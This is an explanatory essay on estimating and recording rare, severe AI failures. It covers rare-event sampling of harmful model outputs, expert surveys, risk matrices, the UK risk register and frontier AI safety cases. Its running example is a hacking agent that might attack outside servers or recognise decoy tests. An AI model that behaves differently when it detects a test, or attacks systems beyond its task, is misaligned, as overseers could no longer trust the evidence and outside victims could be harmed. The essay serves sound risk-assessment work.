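Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having three teams write the same program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a wrong majority at about one in 100 million per hour, with one run every second. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. Proving independence would require measuring how often two versions fail together, which is as hard as the original test. An AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of two monitors also assumes that they fail independently.

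Engineering standards still reflect these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can cheaply run thousands of copies of a model at once. Running 10,000 copies, they could complete three million hour-long hacking tests in less than two weeks. But it is much harder to find three million practice networks that differ from one another and resemble the ones customers will use.

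### Estimating failures too rare to see

Importance sampling can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare failure from fewer attempts. Testers alter the model so that it fails often, then weight each failure by the original model's probability of producing that output divided by the altered model's. For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 attempts, the altered model gives the harmful answer about 250 times. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about one in 10,000. The original model would usually have given no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

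In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare harmful answers from five small open models by adjusting the models' internal activations to make refusals less likely. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Testing each request only once can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but when it answered each 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings.

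The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when it doesn't. For example, the original might have a second harmful answer, also with a probability of one in 10,000, that the altered model gives only once in a million attempts. A sample of 500 will almost always miss that answer, and the estimate will be half the true total. If the answer does appear, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 20%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid using an altered model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for the failure.

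In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each event was the model ranking one particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. The models were tiny, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating it did less well, but better than ordinary sampling.

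That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. They first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without the adjustment. For the rarest events, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but it scored worse than that extrapolation method when the scoring penalized underestimates severely. For a catastrophic failure, an assessor should probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

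Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error across all the settings in one set of misuse experiments was a factor of about 50. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

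Jones and colleagues assume that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the test. If attackers change tactics or customers find new uses, the curve may no longer apply. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach to agents, training them so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. It avoids importance sampling because causing many failures during a test can be dangerous. This concern applies to hacking, since making an agent more likely to attack servers is unsafe unless the network is sealed.

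At best, an assessor can use these methods to determine that the probability of a failure is closer to one in 10,000 than to one in 100 for a stated kind of input. The methods can't yet justify a figure as precise as 0.013% for a deployed agent.

### Asking 272 experts

Tests can't cover most of what people fear from AI, so assessors turn to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

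For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios:

- If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average probability of catastrophe. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.
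- If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

Nobody can combine these figures into one probability of an AI catastrophe. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The risks probably rise and fall together too. If they were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first scenario would be 89%. If the same events lay behind every category, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

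Even the separate figures are less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it covers only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. An average can also hide disagreement. For example, nine answers of 5% and one of 60% have a mean of 10.5%. Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, the figure people will quote. The scale also had a gap, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit any level.

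Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and note that their experts are not trained forecasters and may be unusually worried. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for setting a limit on any of them.

### The extinction tournament, three years later

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on ordinary geopolitical questions, and 80 specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that months of argument did little to close the gap. When Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament's forecasters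 estimated "roughly a 3% chance", they are quoting the specialists' figure, which is about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the participants also answered questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute scored those answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

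Over all the near-term questions, though, including those about subjects other than AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters also didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The scoring is a reason to distrust 2022 forecasts of slow AI progress, but an assessor can't use it to decide whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about its effects.

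### What readers understand by "unlikely"

An assessor who distrusts numbers may use words instead, but readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed on the wording, but *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) reports that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

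Organisations have since published keys that give each word a numerical range. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very unlikely" means a probability of less than 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of how people in 24 countries understood sentences from the panel's reports. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the key when the numerical range appeared next to the words.

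In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) found that a key to probability phrases helps much more when the numbers appear beside the phrase. They gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence agencies' scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. People's interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time without a key and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after the phrase, which still left about a third outside the intended range. Putting the key behind a link or in a pop-up note made no substantial difference, so a key at the back of an assessment probably won't help much.

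The lowest levels of these keys are also too broad for severe AI failures. On the American scale, the bottom term covers 1% to 5%, and a one-in-a-million failure has no term of its own. Writing "very unlikely (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000)" would take little more space and leave the reader much less to interpret.

### Are precise estimates worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They point out that there are no past cases to estimate from, and that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on unique or very rare events. A good record of forecasting elections and wars therefore doesn't make someone's 0.38% estimate of extinction risk reliable. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

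The best evidence for precise numbers comes from Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match common verbal scales, including the one that intelligence analysts use, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. On average, a forecaster who said 65% instead of "likely" was adding information. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring method.

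That finding is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all numerical judgements about politics are arbitrary. It doesn't extend to very rare events, because the tournament had only a few hundred questions. To check whether events rated at one in 10,000 really happen that often, researchers would need tens of thousands of questions at that level. A common scoring method would also barely register the mistakes. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so the expected penalty for a wrong probability is

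$$(\text{forecast} - \text{true probability})^2.$$

Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 on average to a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.0001, even though it overstates the risk a hundredfold. Forecasters can therefore have excellent Brier scores without being good at telling one in 100 from one in 10,000, which is often the distinction that matters for a catastrophe.

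So the two positions conflict less than they seem to. An assessor can ask skilled forecasters whether a contractor will skip its next network scan, score their answers, and treat the difference between 20% and 30% as meaningful. But the same forecasters' estimates of extinction should not be read that precisely.

### Signs of false precision

A reviewer can often spot false precision without knowing much about AI. Suppose an entry gives the annual probability of serious harm as 11.3%, which is the earlier estimate for 1,000 hacking campaigns, reported to one more digit. The entry has no range, so a reader will assume that the assessor has ruled out 5% and 20%. It doesn't mention the evidence, so nobody can see that one input came from records and the others from guesses. It also doesn't show that anyone varied the inputs, although halving all four gives 0.7% and doubling them gives 85%. If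 a figure rests on tests, the reviewer should also ask how many independent trials there were, whether they resembled real use and whether the agent could tell that it was being tested.

The number of digits in an estimate should also depend on how closely the raters agree. Say five engineers estimate the chance that the agent will attack an outside server, and answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The mean is 7.6%, the median is 5% and the geometric mean is 4.6%. Leaving out the highest answer lowers the mean to 4.5%. If choosing a different average or leaving out one engineer can change the first digit, the second digit gives no useful information. "Between 1% and 20%, from five engineers' judgement, with no tests" describes what the engineers know more accurately than "7.6%".

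## Recording unlikely but severe failures in a risk register

After 50 decoy trials without an attack, the developer has an upper bound of 5.8% on how often its new agent attacks an outside system. If the other three estimates still hold and the developer runs 40 test campaigns a year, the upper bound on the annual chance of serious harm is

$$0.02 \times 0.058 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 40 \approx 0.28\%.$$

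The assessor has to enter this in the company's risk register, where managers who have never heard of the decoy will compare it with fraud, fires and lost laptops.

### Filling in an entry

Many registers sort likelihood and severity into bands. Suppose the developer uses these.

| Score | Likelihood per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below $1 million |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | $1 million to $10 million |
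| 3 | 1% to 5% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | $100 million to $1 billion |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above $1 billion |

The assessor defines serious harm as a loss of $10 million to $100 million. For example, a hospital group whose computers were down for five days might lose $20 million. The entry could then look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An agent under test reaches the internet unnoticed, breaks into an outside system and causes serious harm |
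| Likelihood | 2 |
| Severity | 3 |
| Score | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Owner | Head of testing |
| Treatment | Someone other than the contractor scans every network for outside connections before each campaign |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the agent or the contractor changes |

The risk owner should have the authority to stop a test. The treatment should be specific enough for an auditor to check, so "improve network security" is too vague.

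The likelihood and severity scores also have to describe the same event. The upper bound for a break-in of any kind is about 1.4% a year, which is in likelihood band 3. An assessor who combined that band with the loss from a hospital outage would get a score of 9, even though most break-ins would do far less damage.

If the scan finds nine out of ten unnoticed connections, the bound falls to 0.028% and the score to 3. A further precaution could make the harm a hundred times less likely without changing the score, because there is no lower band. A manager who funds only precautions that reduce scores would reject it.

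### How a matrix ranks risks in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Its cells are usually coloured green, yellow or red to show priority, and many organisations also multiply the two scores. With the developer's bands, multiplying the scores can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

| | Annual chance | Loss | Expected annual loss | Scores | Product |
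|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| Risk B | 0.01% | $10 billion | $1 million | 1 and 5 | 5 |

Risk A ranks higher, although B's expected loss is ten times larger. The scores show only the order of the bands, not the distances between them. B's loss is 10,000 times A's, but its severity score is only two and a half times as high. Adding the scores would be more sensible than multiplying them, since most of the bands grow by a constant factor and the scores therefore behave roughly like logarithms. But both risks would then score 6, which still hides the tenfold difference in expected loss.

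Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) found that a ranking can depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. Suppose the developer reverses the numbering of its bands, so that 1 is the worst and a low product means a high priority. Risk A then scores 2 × 4 = 8 and Risk B scores 5 × 1 = 5, so B now ranks first even though the estimates and bands are unchanged.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out when a matrix's colours can agree with expected loss. Cox's modest starting requirement was that every risk in a red cell should have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green one. A red cell then can't share an edge with a green cell, because a risk just on the green side near the edge's high-loss end would have a larger expected loss than one just on the red side near its low-loss end.

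Cox also requires that a small increase in likelihood and severity not take a risk straight from green to red, and that cells with similar levels of risk have the same colour. Under these conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band must be green, and no cell in the second-lowest band of either can be red.

That result is awkward for anyone recording unlikely catastrophes. Cox's proof uses scales that start at zero, as the developer's likelihood scale does. The cell for "below 0.2%" and "above $1 billion" therefore includes a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing just over $1 billion, an expected loss of about a tenth of a cent. No single colour suits every risk in the cell, because red breaks the requirement and green gives Risk B the lowest priority.

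A risk matrix can even do worse than choosing at random. In an example of Cox's, likelihood $p$ and loss $x$ both run from 0 to 1, a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5, and more severe risks are less likely, with $p = 0.75 - x$. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 gets the lowest rating because both values are below 0.5, although its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a loss of 0.1 gets a medium rating, although its expected loss is 0.065. In this example, every risk rated low has a higher expected loss than every risk rated medium. More severe AI risks may often be less likely too, since the worst failures usually need more things to go wrong.

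### Are matrices only for discussion?

Defenders of matrices say critics take the scores too seriously. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and prompts discussion that can be more useful than the rating. Engineers made a similar defence when Bratvold presented the criticisms to the oil industry. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold replied that using matrices means "we are having the wrong conversation".

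There is little evidence that matrices help. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* reports that Thomas and colleagues found more than 100 papers documenting their use. But they found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk management decisions, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The discussions may still be useful, but that doesn't justify sorting the register by score and funding the top ten rows.

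Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with value ranges and probability distributions. That would fix the ranking of Risks A and B, whose probabilities are known, but for an untested agent, a full distribution could easily become another form of false precision. An easier improvement is to write the estimated range next to each band, so that a group can still discuss the grid without losing the numbers behind it.

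### The UK's reasonable worst case

The British government assesses national risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, including floods, pandemics and cyberattacks. Officials write a reasonable worst case for each one. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

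The likelihood score is the chance that the reasonable worst case will happen at least once within a set period. It uses the same five percentage bands as the developer's register, but the period is two years for malicious risks, which can change quickly, and five years for others. The lowest band, below 0.2%, therefore means a chance of less than about 1 in 1,000 a year for an attack and 1 in 2,500 a year for an accident. The severity score depends on the worst effects across seven kinds of harm, such as harm to people and to the economy.

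This system can obscure unlikely disasters in two ways. Officials exclude the most extreme versions of a risk from the reasonable worst case without a published numerical limit. Among the remaining scenarios, those with a 1 in 600 chance can fall in the same lowest likelihood band as those with a 1 in 10 million chance.

The register's pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Officials rate it catastrophic and give it a 5% to 25% chance over five years. According to the guide, the share could be higher, but the score describes only the chosen scenario.

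### What the reviewers criticised

The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the reasonable worst case as a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome. COVID-19 had shown how wrong that judgement could be. Officials ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks but expected it to be influenza. The committee's chair recalled in a House of Lords debate (2023) that officials had told the committee a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died.

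The severity estimate was too low by a factor of about 2,000. At the time, each step on the government's severity scale represented a tenfold increase, so the estimate was more than three steps too low. A better likelihood estimate for the 100-death scenario would not have helped much.

The 2019 assessment also considered only the next two years. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a committee member said the system had a "bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks". In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the committee that the government didn't sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate, and that scales capped at five points understated the most severe ones. On such a scale, a disaster ten times worse than the threshold for a 5 still scores 5.

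An internal Cabinet Office paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists insufficient evidence as one of the problems with assessing a risk. If officials exclude a risk for that reason, readers cannot infer from its absence from the register how likely it is.

The government had also asked engineers to review its method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommends basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood. It also recommends considering several scenarios for a risk, and reviewing a risk whenever the facts change instead of at fixed intervals. Considering several scenarios might have helped with COVID-19, because a planner who had to describe both a mild and a severe coronavirus outbreak could not have treated 100 deaths as the only case.

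The government implemented many of the Academy's recommendations in its 2021–22 assessment. It also accepted many of the Lords committee's, though it said it had already identified many of the improvements itself. It now looks five years ahead for non-malicious risks, has outside experts challenge the scenarios, and assesses long-term risks separately. But the public matrix still shows one reasonable worst case for each entry, and the lowest likelihood band still has no lower limit.

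### Where AI appears in the UK register

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does damage gradually, rather than as an emergency. Its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and gives none of them a likelihood score, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment works less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. The AI entry describes current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible futures and links to other risks. For example, it warns that advanced AI could help someone design a biological weapon or carry out a more sophisticated cyberattack.

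Officials responsible for an emergency risk, such as a cyberattack, must consider how AI affects it whenever they update the register. In February 2026, the minister, Jarvis, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department's own AI risk register already includes them. The guide to the July edition describes several new entries, such as attacks on water infrastructure and a widespread digital failure, but none for loss of control.

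Job losses and biased decisions suit the chronic category, but an agent that shuts down a hospital group causes an emergency within hours. The period to apply is also unclear, since no human intended the attack. If the annual chance is 0.28%, the chance is about 0.56% over two years (band 2) and 1.4% over five years (band 3), so the score would depend on whether officials called the agent's behaviour malicious.

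The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital that can work for a week without computers is better prepared for a rogue AI agent, a criminal gang or a failed software update, and nobody has to estimate the probability of each.

### What AI standards and catalogues require

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that organisations document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, as well as any risks they can't measure. It also states that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is high or low. Under this guidance, a register entry can omit the probability as long as someone records the reason.

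International standards rely more heavily on likelihood. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, advises organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact, as Saeri and colleagues note. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI. The safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer this focus on harm for advanced AI, because ISO 31000 also counts uncertain gains as risks. They add that most standards written specifically for AI predate today's general-purpose systems. An organisation can follow any of these documents and still have no evidence for the likelihood it enters in its risk register.

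US agencies had to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as power and water, by January 2024. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found that most of the assessments didn't fully identify the risks, including how likely they were. None measured the level of risk based on both likelihood and magnitude.

The MIT AI Risk Repository avoids the problem by not estimating probabilities. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories. An assessor can use it to check whether a register is missing a whole category, but not to decide which entry to fund first. A risk may appear in many frameworks only because it is easier to think of, so counting appearances would not settle the order.

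Saeri and colleagues' survey adds expert ratings to those 24 categories. Its average severity scores have some of the same weaknesses as a matrix, because the levels are far apart. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties, while level 5 begins at a million deaths. A risk certain to reach level 3 has an average of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5, although the second risk has an expected death toll of at least 500,000. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. An assessor who copies these ratings into a register should include the chance of catastrophe as well as the average.

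### Severe risks without a defensible probability

An organisation can list risks without a probability separately, as the UK does for chronic risks and OpenAI does with its Research Categories. Nobody then has to invent a probability to keep a risk in the register. However, managers may fund work on only the scored risks. To prevent this, each risk on the separate list also needs an owner, a treatment and a review date.

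A severity trigger is harder to ignore. The developer could require at least half a day of study for every plausible scenario with a severity score of 3 or more, however unlikely it seems. Under a stronger version in NIST's framework, an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. A trigger fails if the severity estimate is too low. If the British government had required a special study of any disease that could kill 1,000 people, its 100-death coronavirus scenario would not have triggered one. Someone other than the owner should therefore choose or check the worst case.

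The register can have a separate field for strength of knowledge. ISO 31000 already includes confidence levels among the factors to consider in an analysis. But recording that the evidence is weak won't change a risk's ranking unless the organisation has a rule for using that information. For example, the developer could choose the likelihood band from the upper end of the range that the evidence allows, and lower it only as more evidence came in.

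| Evidence about the agent | Annual chance of serious harm | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy trials | 0 to 4.7% | 3 |
| 50 trials without an attack | 0 to 0.28% | 2 |
| 358 trials without an attack | 0 to 0.04% | 1 |

This rule gives the head of testing a reason to run more trials. It would also raise the rating of every poorly understood risk, including trivial ones, so it works best when limited to risks above a set severity.

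The assessor can also estimate what a scenario would cost without estimating how likely it is. Insurers do this in the terrorism exercise that Carpenter wants to extend to AI. If all the insurers work from the same scenario, officials can compare their estimates and see whether they could afford to pay.

A cost estimate also makes it possible to work out how likely a harm would have to be to justify a precaution. Suppose scanning the networks costs $8,000 a year and prevents nine in ten of the hospital outages, at $20 million each. The scan pays for itself if the annual chance of an outage is above

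$$\frac{8{,}000}{0.9 \times 20{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.044\%.$$

The assessor can then ask whether the evidence rules out a chance that high. After 50 clean trials it doesn't, so the scan is easy to justify. After 358, the upper bound is slightly below the break-even point, so to justify the scan the assessor would have to include patients' safety or the smaller break-ins it would also prevent. The result depends on the scenario, because a calculation that assumes a fixed $20 million outage doesn't account for a failure that costs $2 billion.

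For the hacking test, the developer can combine these methods by keeping the original entry and adding four fields.

| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Range behind the likelihood | 0 to 0.28% a year |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak on whether the agent attacks outside systems: 50 decoy trials, and nobody has checked whether it can recognise a decoy |
| Loss in a fixed scenario | $20 million if a hospital group loses its computers for five days |
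| Further study | Required because severity is 3: check whether the agent recognises the decoy, then complete 358 trials |

If the developer switches to a new agent before the review, the upper end of the range goes back to 4.7% and the likelihood score goes back to 3.

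## Arguing in a safety case that a severe failure is unlikely

After 358 decoy trials without an attack, the developer would record in its register an annual chance of serious harm of no more than 0.04%. A board member reading that entry can't tell why the agent's behavior with a decoy should predict its behavior near a real server. In a safety case, the developer has to give the reasons one step at a time, so that a reviewer can point out any step that is wrong.

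### Claims, evidence and doubts

Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, offer a pattern for arguing that a model's hacking ability is not dangerous. The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it:

- The system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards.
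- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The developer then divides each sub-claim further, until test results or other evidence can support each part directly. Both sub-claims have to be true, so a strong argument about conventional attacks can't make up for a weak one about novel attacks. The claim about novel attacks is much harder to support, because testers can measure how well a model carries out known kinds of attack but can't write a test for a kind that nobody has invented.

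The template is an inability argument, because it depends on the system lacking the capability to do harm. Barrett, Fox and colleagues contrast this with two other kinds of argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). In a control argument, the system could cause the harm but something stops it. In a trustworthiness argument, it could but people can rely on it not to. They thought inability arguments might be adequate for the models of early 2025. That is no longer a safe assumption for hacking, because OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and so can't base a safety case on their absence.

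The agent in the hacking test is designed to break into machines, so its developer needs the other two kinds of argument. Suppose the top claim is that this year's 40 campaigns have less than a 1% chance of seriously harming anyone outside the company. The case might look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| No practice network has a connection to the internet | An independent scan before each campaign | Someone may open a connection for a software update after the scan |
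| The agent attacks outside systems in no more than one in 120 opportunities | 358 decoy trials without an attack | The agent may have recognised the decoy |
| Staff would stop an attack before it did serious harm | Drills in which staff spotted a staged attack | The drills took place during the day, but the agent also runs at night |

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if it were right. The people who built a system are badly placed to find defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues want challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument, including some from outside the company. They also suggest ordering the doubts by how much each one would lower confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. The doubt about the software update may matter less than the doubt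 about the decoy, but someone can resolve it in an hour by scanning again just before the campaign starts, so it makes sense to start with it.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The sub-claim about the decoy contains a probability, one in 120, which is different from the developer's confidence that the sub-claim is true. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, we can be 95% confident in this one. If the forecaster instead gives a 30% chance of rain, we might have high or low confidence in that figure, depending on who made the forecast and how.

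The two are easy to confuse in the hacking test because the number of trials, 358, was calculated at 95% confidence. If the developer doubts that the decoy fooled the agent or that the trials were independent, its confidence in the sub-claim should be below 95%.

A developer can be more confident in a claim by making it weaker. For example, 358 trials can't support much confidence that an agent will never attack an outside system, but they give far better support to the claim that it attacks in no more than one in 120 opportunities. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues use, advise developers who want to establish a probability to state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly. That seems right, because a reader can then check whether the evidence supports the number.

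The confidence a safety case needs to provide depends on how dangerous the system is. Safety standards for cars and aircraft specify how much assurance work each level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough.

### Seven claims at 95%

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small fragment of the cyber template. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two formulas from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method.

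The product method multiplies the confidence in each component. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the seven, the overall confidence is

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

This assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method needs no such assumption. It adds up the doubts, which are 5% each, and subtracts the total from 1:

$$1 - 7 \times 0.05 = 0.65.$$

If a safety case depends on seven components and the developer knows only that each has 95% confidence, the overall confidence could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 65% if no two components ever fail together, and 95% if all seven always fail together.

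To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3% under either method. A complete case would have many more components than this fragment, so the table extends the product method to longer arguments.

| Components that must all hold | Overall confidence if each has 95% | Confidence each needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence, particularly in components that involve judgements about the future. Yet 95% is a modest target, because a regulator that approved 20 systems on cases that each deserved exactly 95% confidence should expect one of the top claims to be false.

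The confidence in each component usually comes from experts. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which language models replace the experts, mainly because other people can repeat the exercise and it may be easier to see how the panel reached its answer. Repeatability is useful for an auditor, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake every time. The estimates from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts sometimes differed from those of human experts by more than a factor of ten. A panel of models is probably better at finding reasons for doubt than at deciding whether confidence in a component should be 95% or 99.3%.

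The seven-component result also depends on how the argument is structured. Barrett and colleagues caution that confidence might be easier to reach if several different arguments supported the same claim. This is true of the hacking case, because its sub-claims describe successive defences. If no network has a connection, nobody outside gets hurt, whatever the agent does. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in each of the three sub-claims, any one of which would be enough. If they are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the developer can be 99.9% confident in the top claim.

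But suppose the scans, the decoy trials and the drills all rely on the same logging software, and there is a 5% chance that it misses the relevant traffic. All three defences could then fail together, so the developer could not be much more than 95% confident in the top claim. A reviewer should look for shared assumptions before multiplying the defences' failure probabilities together.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

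A safety case may conclude that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. That figure holds only if the argument is sound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

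Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

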